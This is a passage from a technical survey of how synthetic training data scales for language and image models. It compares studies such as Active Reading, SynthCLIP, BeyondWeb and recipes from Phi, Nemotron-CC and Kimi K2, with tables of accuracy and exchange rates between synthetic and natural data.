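*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same collection with up to 700 million synthetic tokens. It compared EntiGraph with rephrasing, question-answer pairs and Active Reading, in which the generator produces its own study strategies for each document. With any one method alone, accuracy eventually levelled off below the 65.3% that a copy of the model without continued training achieved when a search system gave it relevant passages from the books.

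Mixing question-answer pairs and Active Reading documents in equal parts removed the plateau. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of tokens up to the 700-million-token limit, where it reached 67.0%. Asking the generator to focus each document on a particular question made the growth steeper and raised the final score to 68.2%.

Question-answer pairs and documents seem to teach different things. Adding question-answer pairs about unrelated medical records worked better than training only on documents about the books, and adding pairs about the books worked better still. The medical pairs can't have taught the model any facts about the books, so they probably taught it how to recall and use facts it had already stored.

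Like the SynthLLM team, Han and colleagues report that larger models need fewer synthetic tokens. According to their fitted curves, a model with 14 billion parameters would need synthetic data 102 times the size of the original collection to match the search-based system, and one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times. The runs stopped at 88 million tokens, or about 50 times the collection, so the figure for the smallest model is an extrapolation of roughly 15 times. This is still far smaller than SynthLLM's extrapolation.

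*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Active Reading, found no plateau for the method at a larger scale. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of text generated from Wikipedia articles. Accuracy on obscure factual questions was 16% with repeated training on the original articles, 26% with paraphrases, 48% with question-answer pairs and 66% with Active Reading. Gains from paraphrases and question-answer pairs levelled off, but accuracy with Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words.

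The size of the source collection may explain much of the disagreement. The Wikipedia set contained roughly 6,000 articles, so 4 billion words is about 700,000 words per article. Han's team generated about 2.6 million tokens for each of their 265 documents. A plateau reported only as a total token count, such as 300 billion, is hard to apply to other collections because it omits the amount of source material.

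Lin and colleagues later generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles to train another 8-billion-parameter model. It outperformed Llama 3.1 405B on factual questions, so a trillion synthetic tokens can be useful, but the team didn't publish a curve showing where the gains slowed. They found that adding more articles made the model worse at recalling the original set. Raising the learning rate and greatly increasing the amount of ordinary pretraining data in the mix restored its recall, even with the same number of training steps on the original set.

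These experiments rarely used synthetic data alone. The models had already trained on trillions of natural tokens, and most of the continued-pretraining runs included at least 10% natural text to keep the models from forgetting what they had learned.

### Designed data for recommendations

A study from Meta followed loss instead of accuracy, and over far more tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 163 billion tokens. Half was general text. The rest was synthetic data based on an online marketplace, in three forms:

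- descriptions of items
- statements of how often people interested in one item are also interested in another
- invented browsing histories, made by walking at random between related items

Programs produced most of this data by filling in templates and following links, so it is synthetic in a broader sense than text written by a language model. For each type of data, loss on held-out examples closely followed a power law with a floor. The exponent was 0.45 to 0.59 for browsing histories and 0.28 to 0.36 for the statements about pairs of items. For general text, which the models already predicted well, the exponent was only 0.02 to 0.03.

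Zhang and colleagues argue that raw records of user behaviour don't scale this well because they reflect which items a website displayed as well as what people wanted. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it on language models. The evidence comes from another team's system, PLUM, in which a model with 3 billion parameters did not clearly outperform one with 900 million. Zhang and colleagues also attribute that result to a shortage of training data, which could happen with good data too. In their own direct comparison, four small recommendation models, none of them language models, predicted real behaviour better after training on the synthetic histories than on the real ones, but this comparison doesn't give a scaling curve for either kind of data.

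Predictable loss on synthetic histories is also of limited value for predicting real customers, because the held-out histories were random walks too. The synthetic dataset was small enough that the models went through it six or seven times. The smallest model did better than the largest on histories built from unfamiliar links, which the team attributes to larger models memorising repeated data. In a separate test with a small set of histories, loss began to rise after about 16 passes, regardless of model size.

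In a later experiment on data from a social media company, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,104 billion tokens and saw "no saturation". This shows that 300 billion tokens isn't a general limit for continued training on mixtures that include synthetic data. It doesn't refute the forecast for mathematics, which used a different task and measure.

### Why accuracy and loss level off for different reasons

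Loss falls with every small increase in the probability of a correct token, but accuracy rises only when a whole answer becomes right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model has the same probability of error at each step, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Suppose also that this error probability halves whenever the training data quadruples, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor.

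| Relative amount of data | Chance of error per step | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 19% |
| 4 | 4% | 44% |
| 16 | 2% | 67% |
| 64 | 1% | 82% |
| 256 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 1,024 | 0.25% | 95% |

Accuracy rises by 25 points with the first quadrupling of the data and by only 5 with the last, although each quadrupling removes the same share of the remaining errors. Part of any accuracy plateau therefore comes from approaching 100%. When accuracy levels off well below that, as in the SynthLLM forecast, the remaining problems may be too hard for the model, the generator's unverified answers to those problems may be wrong, or the test itself may contain mistakes. For questions about a set of books, the answers may not follow from the generator's source text.

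Loss can plateau because the test text is unpredictable, because it differs from the training text, or because the model overfits, as with shuffled paraphrases in pretraining. Accuracy doesn't have to plateau at the same time. A model can learn from a few question-answer pairs how to use facts it already has, while its loss on ordinary text barely changes. It can also keep getting better at predicting the wording of solutions without solving more problems.

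Fitting the same kind of formula to both measures hides a difference in what E means. In a pretraining law, E is mostly the unpredictability of natural text. In the SynthLLM law, it is the share of MATH problems that a particular Llama model would still get wrong after unlimited training on one generator's answers. Using a better generator or checking its answers could lower that share without changing how natural text scales.

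## Image models trained on generated images

Images allow a more direct comparison of real and synthetic data than mathematics problems do, because researchers have trained the same networks on natural and generated versions of the same datasets. The results are less favourable to synthetic data than those for rephrased text.

### Generators, classifiers and CLIP

Most current text-to-image generators are diffusion models. During training, random noise is added to real images, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step, often for about 50 steps. Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of these experiments, was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about 2 billion captioned web images.

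At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the guidance scale sets how much the program exaggerates the difference between them. A high scale produces pictures that match the prompt closely but resemble one another, much as a low temperature makes generated text more predictable.

Researchers have used these pictures to train two kinds of network. One is a supervised classifier, which chooses one label from a fixed list. Its loss works like a language model's, with labels in place of tokens. The standard dataset is ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

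CLIP consists of one network for images and one for text. Training makes the output for each picture more similar to the output for its own caption than to the outputs for other captions. The trained model has no fixed list of labels and can classify pictures without training on them, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A program compares the picture with sentences such as "a photo of a canoe" and picks the closest match.

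### Classifiers level off early

Most later work starts from Fan, Chen and colleagues' *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now* (2023). They generated synthetic versions of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Muse, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on natural photographs. From 125,000 to 4 million training images, the loss followed a power law, D^(-k), where D is the number of images. Even with the best prompts and guidance scale, k was clearly smaller than for natural photographs. The formula assumes that loss can keep falling toward zero, so a curve that was levelling off at a higher loss would also appear to have a smaller k.

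The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a second set of real test photographs for the ImageNet classes. All the synthetic images come from Stable Diffusion. The "caption" prompts combine the class name with a captioning model's description of an ImageNet photograph.

| Training images | Natural | Caption prompts, guidance 2 | Class names, guidance 2 | Class names, guidance 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
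| 125,000 | 36.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| 500,000 | 55.7% | 36.7% | 33.8% | 23.4% |
| 1 million | 66.7% | 45.3% | 39.1% | 25.2% |
| 4 million | – | 52.7% | 44.3% | 25.8% |
| 64 million | – | 55.0% | 46.0% | 26.9% |

With caption prompts, 500,000 synthetic images are about as useful for training as 125,000 natural ones, a ratio of four to one. The ratio is the same at 1 million synthetic images, which match 250,000 natural ones (45.1%). But 64 million synthetic images don't quite match 500,000 natural ones, a ratio worse than 128 to one.

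Fan and colleagues suggest that the curve bends after 4 million images because the network is too small. With a larger network, the loss kept falling on a roughly straight line up to 8 million. But the smaller network reached 68.8% accuracy when trained on all 1.3 million natural photographs, so its size can't be the main reason it stayed at 55% with 64 million synthetic ones.

The prompts and guidance scale matter more than the number of images. With class names as prompts and a guidance scale of 7.5, going from 1 million to 64 million images adds less than two points of accuracy. Theory predicts this early levelling-off when a generator leaves out rare cases or produces too few of them. In a separate comparison using 1.3 million images and caption prompts, raising the guidance scale from 2 to 10 made the images easier for an existing classifier to recognise but lowered the ImageNet accuracy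 of a classifier trained on them from 55% to 34%.

### Classes the generator gets wrong

The average curve doesn't show the large differences between classes. For some, such as bighorn sheep and spotlights, synthetic images gave better results than natural ones at under a million images in total, and their lead was growing. For others, more images barely helped. The worst classes for Stable Diffusion included tiger cat, vine snake, letter opener, flute and espresso machine.

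To find out why, Fan and colleagues measured how often a classifier trained on natural images recognised the synthetic pictures as the intended class. Classes with more recognisable pictures had steeper curves, while variety within a class made almost no difference. They conclude that most of the gap with natural images comes from concepts the generators can't generate accurately.

That is probably right for snakes and dog breeds, which differ in small details, but it is less convincing for wall clocks and mushrooms, which are also on the list. A generator can surely draw a mushroom, but ImageNet has separate classes for several kinds of fungus, and its "mushroom" photographs may not match what the word alone suggests. Some of the failures may come from the class names rather than the generator's abilities. Either way, adding more images doesn't help because they repeat the same mistake.

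### Sketches and other renditions

Synthetic training images can work better than real ones when the test images don't look like ImageNet photographs. Two such test sets are ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures.

| Training images | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
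| 1.3 million natural | 68.8% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| 4 million synthetic, caption prompts | 52.7% | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| 4 million synthetic, 80 sentence templates | 47.4% | 66.4% | 42.6% |
| 64 million synthetic, 80 sentence templates | 49.6% | 69.3% | 44.7% |

The templates are standard CLIP sentences with a blank for the class name. They work worse than captions for ordinary photographs but far better for renditions, most likely because some specify a sketch, a cartoon or a sculpture. Stable Diffusion's training data included many such pictures, while ImageNet's training set is almost entirely photographs. The advantage therefore resembles the gap-filling in the 22-billion-parameter language experiment. It doesn't show that models learn more general concepts from synthetic pictures, since a developer could also collect real sketches.

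### The exchange rate for CLIP

For CLIP, Fan and colleagues used up to 371 million captions from LAION-400M, another collection of web images. They trained one series of models on the original images and another on images Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. In a third series, each caption had both images, and the training program picked one at random each time. All the models made 32 passes over their data.

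The loss on zero-shot ImageNet classification followed a power law up to about 64 million captions in all three series. The slope was slightly flatter for synthetic images than for natural ones, but the difference was much smaller than for classifiers. The next table gives average zero-shot accuracy on 15 other classification tasks, including food, cars, textures and satellite photographs.

| Captions (millions) | Synthetic images | Natural images | Both |
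|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 9.9% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 21.0% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| 16 | 33.9% | 49.8% | 51.9% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| 371 | 48.8% | 65.7% | 66.1% |

With 16 million captions, synthetic images do slightly better than natural images with 4 million. With 371 million, they do slightly worse than natural images with 16 million. Interpolating between the measured sizes gives the number of natural examples that each synthetic one is worth:

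| Synthetic examples (millions) | Worth on the 15 tasks | Worth on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 371 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The exchange rate gets steadily worse with scale on both measures, but at the largest size it is more than four times better on ImageNet than on the other measure. Much of that difference comes from a few unusual tasks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, account for 36% of the gap between natural and synthetic images at 371 million captions. The 371 million synthetic images are worth fewer than 4 million natural ones on CIFAR-10 and nearly 32 million on pictures of food.

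The decline is too fast to result from the generator's limited training data alone. If that were the only flaw, the surrogate-data formula n0/(n0 + m) would give a rate of 0.84, where n0 is about 2 billion natural examples and m is 371 million synthetic ones. The measured values of 0.04 and 0.18 imply that the generator has flaws that more training data of the same kind wouldn't fix.

### Why mixing helps less at scale

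Adding synthetic images to natural ones raises average accuracy by 6.6 points with 1 million captions and 8.1 points with 2 million. The gain falls to 2.1 points at 16 million and to less than 1 point at 64 million. The effect is close to zero at 256 million captions, where the mixture does 0.3 points worse than natural images alone, and at 371 million, where it does 0.4 points better.

The comparison favours the mixture in one respect, because the synthetic images are compared with repeated data instead of fresh data, as paraphrases are when a developer has a fixed corpus. A model trained on a million natural images sees each of them 32 times, while the mixture replaces about half of those repeats with a second picture for the same caption. Adding the synthetic images helps about as much as adding 0.8 million natural pairs when there are 1 million captions, but only about as much as adding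 6 million when there are 16 million captions.

### Generating the captions too

The "synthetic" data in that experiment still had natural captions. *SynthCLIP* (Hammoud, Itani and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic captions too. A Mistral language model wrote them from a list of 500,000 concepts, and Stable Diffusion generated the images. The team compared CLIP models trained on this data with CLIP models trained on natural image-caption pairs from two public collections.

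| Training pairs | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy after fitting a simple classifier on top |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million natural | 14.9% | 63.3% |
| 8.8 million natural | 33.6% | 76.7% |
| 3 million synthetic | 9.5% | 63.7% |
| 10 million synthetic | 20.9% | 72.5% |
| 20 million synthetic | 28.0% | 74.6% |
| 30 million synthetic | 30.5% | 75.0% |

The last column is an average over nine other datasets. On both measures, 30 million synthetic pairs fell slightly short of 8.8 million natural ones. Synthetic data did better at retrieval, which means finding the right picture for a caption or the right caption for a picture. 20 million synthetic pairs matched 8.8 million natural ones at finding pictures and beat them at finding captions, 75.7% to 71.7%. This may be because generated pictures follow their captions closely, while web captions often describe something that isn't visible.

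Natural captions seem to account for much of the value in the earlier experiment. Fan and colleagues also generated pictures for the natural captions in CC12M, the source of the 8.8 million natural pairs here, and their model reached 35.7% on ImageNet. Hammoud and colleagues got only 18.5% with 8.8 million generated captions. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different training settings and possibly different numbers of captions, but the difference is large. People's captions reflect how often things appear together in the world, and a language model loses that information when it invents a scene for each concept on a list.

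### Retrieving the originals

A developer who needs training pictures could generate them with Stable Diffusion or search for them in LAION-2B, the dataset Stable Diffusion learned from. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared the two options by fine-tuning an existing CLIP model for five classification tasks. They used either pictures generated for each class or natural pictures retrieved from LAION-2B by matching captions. In both cases they kept the 30% of pictures that best fitted the class name.

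Retrieved pictures did at least as well as generated ones on every task. The difference was largest for identifying aircraft models. Before fine-tuning, a simple classifier on top of CLIP's image network was right 64.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated pictures raised this to 68.7%, while fine-tuning on the same number of retrieved pictures raised it to 82.7%. Matching 15,000 retrieved pictures took about 33 times as many generated ones (500,000).

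Aircraft was also the only task on which more generated pictures kept helping. For textures, accuracy rose up to 110,000 generated pictures and then fell. For ImageNet, cars and flowers, adding generated pictures lowered zero-shot accuracy. Even for aircraft, adding generated pictures to the full set of retrieved ones made the model worse.

The generated aircraft often had details wrong. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many of the pictures showed a different arrangement. Generators also leave faint blurs and distortions. To test the effect of these separately, the team added noise to retrieved pictures and had Stable Diffusion remove it. With moderate noise, this introduces the distortions but leaves the engines in place. Any amount of noise lowered accuracy on aircraft, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed until the noise was fairly strong. Even pictures distorted enough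 to damage the engines gave better results than fully generated ones. Distortions and errors in content therefore both matter, but the errors in content seem to matter more.

These are fine-tuning results, and the CLIP model had already trained on LAION-2B, so they don't show how many synthetic images are worth one real image in pretraining. Retrieval also requires access to the generator's training data, which most companies don't publish. The comparison does show that some of the reported benefit of synthetic images comes from choosing images suited to the task. Earlier studies had compared targeted synthetic images with general web images, which gave the synthetic ones an advantage unrelated to how they were made.

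### Newer generators make worse training data

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the improvements in image generators since Stable Diffusion 1.5 have made their pictures better training data. The team generated 100,000 pictures with each of thirteen open generators released from 2022 to 2025, using the names of 200 ImageNet classes. They trained a classifier on each set, then tested it on natural photographs and on new pictures from the same generator.

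| Source of training images | Release year | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on its own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
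| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator gave the best result and one of the newest gave the worst. The other three generators were "distilled" versions that need only a few steps per picture, and they scored between 10% and 16%. Results generally declined with newer generators, though Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than versions 2.1 and XL. The same decline appeared in models trained to locate or outline objects.

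A classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures correctly labels almost every new Qwen-Image picture but only one natural photograph in ten. The last column suggests that the generator's pictures of each class are so uniform that the classes are easy to tell apart, so the classifier never learns the harder distinctions. Testing only on synthetic data would have ranked the generators in almost the reverse order.

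The team measured this uniformity with two statistics. Density is high when many generated pictures cluster around the same natural ones, and coverage is the share of natural pictures that have a generated one nearby. Classifiers did better when coverage was high and density was low. Many of the worst generators had high density, while a few, including Stable Diffusion XL and Sana, were low on both, which means their pictures were unlike natural photographs overall.

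Fine detail was a separate problem. The team trained one set of classifiers on depth maps, which preserve shapes but remove colour and texture, and another on patches nine pixels wide, which show texture but no overall shape. The gap between natural and synthetic data was much larger for textures than for shapes. Part of the damage comes from the compression these generators use to save computation. Compressing and restoring natural photographs reduced accuracy from 73.0% to about 70%, and from 51.6% to about 37% on versions containing only fine detail. But the losses were nearly the same for the compression systems of Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and Flux, so compression can't explain why newer generators do worse.

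The size of the decline may partly reflect the settings, because all the undistilled generators used a guidance scale of 2, and Fan and colleagues had found that the best scale differs between generators. Progress in image generation also hasn't always made the training data worse. They found that training on images from Imagen, the strongest of their three generators, gave 61.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 55.0% for Stable Diffusion.

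Still, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) also found a decline. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, they trained classifiers for 100 ImageNet classes on 130,000 pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion. Accuracy was 59% with versions 1.4 and 1.5, 56% with 2.1 and 53% with XL. They also blame a lack of variety. Companies tune newer generators to give users attractive pictures that fit the prompt. A good answer to "a picture of a canoe" is a clear canoe in the middle of the frame, but a classifier also needs canoes that are upside down, half hidden or strapped to a car.

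### Detailed prompts

Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated the test with prompts of two or three sentences that a language model wrote to describe natural photographs from the training set. Accuracy rose, especially for the newer generators, and coverage increased. Textures and fine detail hardly improved because a caption doesn't specify them.

For Qwen-Image, Flux-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy also scaled much better with the number of pictures per class when the prompts were detailed captions instead of class names. The team then reduced the number of different captions to 100 per class and generated five pictures from each. This hurt these three generators more than the older ones that work well with class names. Most of the variety in a recent generator's pictures therefore has to come from the prompts, and making more pictures from the same prompt adds little.

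This qualifies the finding about newer generators, because they follow instructions well and may be useful to a developer who can supply enough varied ones. However, the captions came from 100,000 correctly labeled natural photographs, and a developer who had those could train on them directly, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge.

### Generating harder examples

Askari-Hemmat and colleagues looked for variety in a different way. In their method, "deliberate practice", a classifier first trains on ordinary synthetic pictures. When its accuracy on a set of natural photographs stops improving, the generator makes new pictures that the classifier finds difficult, and training continues on the larger set. The measure of difficulty is the entropy of the classifier's predictions:

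H = -Σ p(y)·ln p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the classifier gives to label y. H is zero when the classifier is certain and highest when it gives every label the same probability. At each step of generation, the program estimates what the finished picture will look like and adjusts it to raise H. This takes 1.8 times as long per picture, but the team found that it used about a fifth as much compute as generating a large pool and keeping only the difficult pictures. Adjusting too strongly lowers accuracy, probably because the pictures no longer show the right object.

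On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 640,000 such images gave better results than 13 million ordinary ones, about 20 times as many. On 100 classes, 400,000 did as well as 3 million ordinary ones. The team describes this as an improvement in the scaling law, and the improvement is large at these sizes.

Deliberate practice does much less to raise the highest accuracy that synthetic data can reach. In longer runs with all 1,000 classes, 9.1 million pictures gave an accuracy of 55.1%, compared with 54% for 64 million ordinary synthetic pictures in earlier work by Fan and colleagues. Training on just 1.3 million natural photographs gave 82.6%. With 100 classes, accuracy was 74.3% with deliberate practice, 73.3% with a larger ordinary synthetic set and 88.5% with natural photographs. The classifier's uncertainty indicates which pictures are worth generating, but it can't correct the generator's mistakes,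 such as drawing the wrong kind of snake.

### More favourable results from 2026

*GMAIL* (2026) treats generated and natural pictures as two different kinds of input and trains a model to align them. Its retrieval scores kept rising as the set of generated pictures grew from the size of COCO, a fairly small captioned dataset, to that of CC3M and then CC12M. With the largest set, the model ranked the correct caption first for 50.9% of pictures. More generated pictures were still useful at that scale, but the results don't show how many it takes to match one natural picture. The approach makes sense if much of the harm from generated pictures comes from consistent differences in appearance, which a model could learn to discount.

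Mixtures of real and generated images also work well for training image generators. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) trained six generators on ImageNet photographs mixed with pictures from a Flux model. It measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and natural pictures (lower is better).

| Synthetic share | FID | Diversity |
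|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

Diversity measures how much pictures generated from the same prompt differ. Using up to 75% synthetic data did not worsen FID or diversity and may have helped slightly. Removing the last quarter of natural data doubled the FID and reduced diversity. Synthetic data also made pictures match their prompts better. The small differences among the first five rows could be noise, but the jump in the last row is too large to be.

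The experiment covers only one scale, and Aubin and colleagues leave the effect on large training runs to future work. Their public dataset of 104 million images is about 13% synthetic. In the CLIP experiments, the benefit of mixing had almost disappeared by 64 million captions, so a synthetic share that works on ImageNet may not be the best for a dataset as large as theirs.

### How much of the source survives

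An image generated from a class name is like textbook-style text in that almost all of its content comes from the generator. As scale increases, it takes more of either to match the same amount of natural data.

Prompts that keep more information from a natural source produce better training images. With captions taken from ImageNet photographs, Stable Diffusion's curve flattened at 55% instead of 46%, and natural captions appear to have worked much better for CLIP than invented ones. But even a detailed caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, such as the pattern of a snake's scales, while a rewritten web page can keep nearly every fact in the original.

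In the closest equivalent to rephrasing, Geng and colleagues added noise to natural pictures and had Stable Diffusion restore them. The restored pictures kept most of their source's content. As training data, they did better than pictures generated from scratch but never better than the originals. Rephrased text had its largest advantage when models trained on it together with natural text, but this test used restored pictures only as a replacement for the originals, so it leaves open whether mixing the two would do better than the originals alone.

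## Large training runs and published recipes

Companies that train large language models often describe their data in technical reports, along with the model's benchmark scores. They rarely train a second model of the same size without synthetic data, because that would cost as much as the first. Their reports therefore show that a recipe works at a scale few controlled experiments reach, but not how much the synthetic data contributed. These companies also publish smaller comparisons, but most measure benchmark accuracy instead of loss.

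### From textbooks to rewritten web pages

Microsoft's Phi models drew wide attention to textbook-style data. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) reports that the first Phi model, with 1.3 billion parameters, solved 50.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, rivalling models ten times larger. Of its 7 billion training tokens, 6 billion were filtered code, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), Microsoft's report on Phi-1.5. Tramel instead counts all 7 billion as synthetic textbooks. For Phi-1.5, Microsoft added about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style text on 20,000 topics, which raised the synthetic share to 78%.

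Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, used a more varied mixture. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists the training tokens as 40% synthetic, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code (some of it synthetic) and 10% books, academic papers and similar sources. At least 55% of the tokens were therefore generated by a model. The synthetic 40% contained only 290 billion unique tokens, and Phi-4 made 13.8 passes over them, which implies a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

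Microsoft chose these shares after trial runs of 1 trillion tokens. In a run of that length, a 40% share amounts to only about 1.4 passes over the synthetic text. Unless the team used a smaller pool of synthetic text for the trials, it couldn't tell from them whether 40% would still be the best share after nearly 14 passes.

Textbooks are hard to scale because the developer has to list everything a model should know. Maini, Seto and colleagues avoided this in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) with a method called WRAP. They had the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrite C4 pages in four styles, then trained on the rewrites together with natural text. According to Tramel, 85 billion tokens with rephrasing did as well as 300 billion natural tokens. Replacing the rewrites with simple alterations to the text worked much worse. Maini and colleagues attribute the gain partly to higher quality and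 partly to a variety of styles that "closely reflects downstream evaluation style".

### Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb

NVIDIA applied rephrasing to a much larger corpus. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that the strict filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM remove 90% of the data, which leaves too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. They relaxed some filters, combined several quality classifiers and added rewritten text. Tramel puts the result at 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion (30%) are synthetic. Because the team changed the filtering and added rephrasing at the same time, we can't tell from the corpus's overall gains how much rephrasing contributed.

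*BeyondWeb* tests the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC separately. DatologyAI developed BeyondWeb and sells it as part of its data curation product. The company trained models on mixtures of 40% synthetic text and 60% RedPajama, a web corpus with little curation. The table shows average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
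|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama alone | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| With WRAP-style questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| With Cosmopedia textbooks and stories | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| With Nemotron-CC synthetic text | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

The 3-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Cosmopedia, 60.8% to 58.6%, after both trained on 180 billion tokens. However, Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the larger model trained on it nearly three times. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with Nemotron-CC also slightly outperformed the 8-billion-parameter Cosmopedia model, but no 3-billion-parameter model matched the 8-billion-parameter model trained with Nemotron-CC.

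BeyondWeb led RedPajama by 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 points at the three model sizes, which suggests that the benefit doesn't disappear quickly as models grow. These results are weak evidence about scaling exponents, because they cover only three sizes and the smallest model trained on far more text than the others.

The source pages also differ. BeyondWeb rewrites selected pages from DCLM, while the WRAP-style baseline rewrites RedPajama, so BeyondWeb's synthetic text comes from better pages as well as different prompts. A smaller test in the same paper suggests that source quality explains only part of the lead. When half of each training set was good natural pages, rewriting good pages for the other half gave 49.2% accuracy, compared with 48.6% for rewriting randomly chosen pages.

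The 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion tokens with BeyondWeb to match 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a 7.7-fold reduction in training tokens. Tramel estimates that with an 8-billion-parameter generator, generation and training together would take 17% of the compute of the RedPajama run. That estimate treats all 23.2 billion tokens as synthetic and leaves out the compute for reading the source pages. Correcting both gives about 16%, or roughly a sixfold reduction in total compute.

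### Continuing a page instead of rewriting it

Another *BeyondWeb* experiment tested whether a developer who runs out of web text can have a generator continue existing pages. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B the second half of each paragraph and asked it to continue in the same style. They avoided the first half because the generator might have memorised how the paragraph ended. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens.

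| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion natural tokens, repeated twice | 45.5% |
| 10 billion natural tokens and 10 billion of continuations | 46.2% |
| 20 billion natural tokens | 46.2% |
| 10 billion natural tokens and 10 billion of rewrites of the same text | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb mixture | 50.4% |

In DatologyAI's experiment, simple continuations did as well as fresh natural text, which was only 0.7 points better than repetition. The gain was small, as DatologyAI concludes, but this is mainly because scores on these benchmarks barely differ between one pass over the data and two. The rewrites beat fresh text by 3 points, even though they came from pages already in the training set. This is hard to explain by the amount of information in the text, and suggests that the text's form matters a great deal for these tests.

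### Rephrasing in Kimi K2

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). Moonshot's pipeline took text rich in factual knowledge and rewrote it in different styles and from different perspectives. The pipeline rewrote long documents one section at a time, using the previous rewritten section as a guide, according to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025).

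*kimi K2*, a set of technical notes on the model, reports a separate comparison on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Repeating the original text over several epochs gave 23.8% accuracy, while using ten rephrasings gave 28.9%. Tramel reports that training once on each of ten rephrasings also did at least as well as training ten times on one rephrasing.

Repetition is the right baseline for a fixed corpus, but the comparison covers only one benchmark, and the baseline may have repeated the data more than the few times that usually work well. Moonshot also rephrased its actual training data at most twice, so the gain from ten rephrasings isn't an estimate of the finished model's gain.

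### Which prompts, and on what source text

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, by Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, mostly at Hugging Face, is the widest comparison of recipes. They generated over a trillion tokens and trained models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens each. By default, half of the training text was synthetic and half came from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages with high scores for educational value. The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks for models trained on rewrites by a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

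| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-HQ alone | 11.8 |
| DCLM alone | 13.8 |
| With mathematical problems | 15.3 |
| With tables | 14.8 |
| With question-answer pairs | 14.6 |
| With FAQs | 14.5 |
| With tutorials | 14.3 |
| With continuations | 13.7 |
| With Wikipedia-style rewrites | 13.1 |
| With extracted knowledge | 11.8 |

The team mostly compares its results with DCLM, the strongest natural corpus it tested, and concludes that most earlier prompts add little to curated web text. But nearly every prompt improved on FineWeb-HQ, the corpus the team rewrote, and even continuations added 1.9 points.

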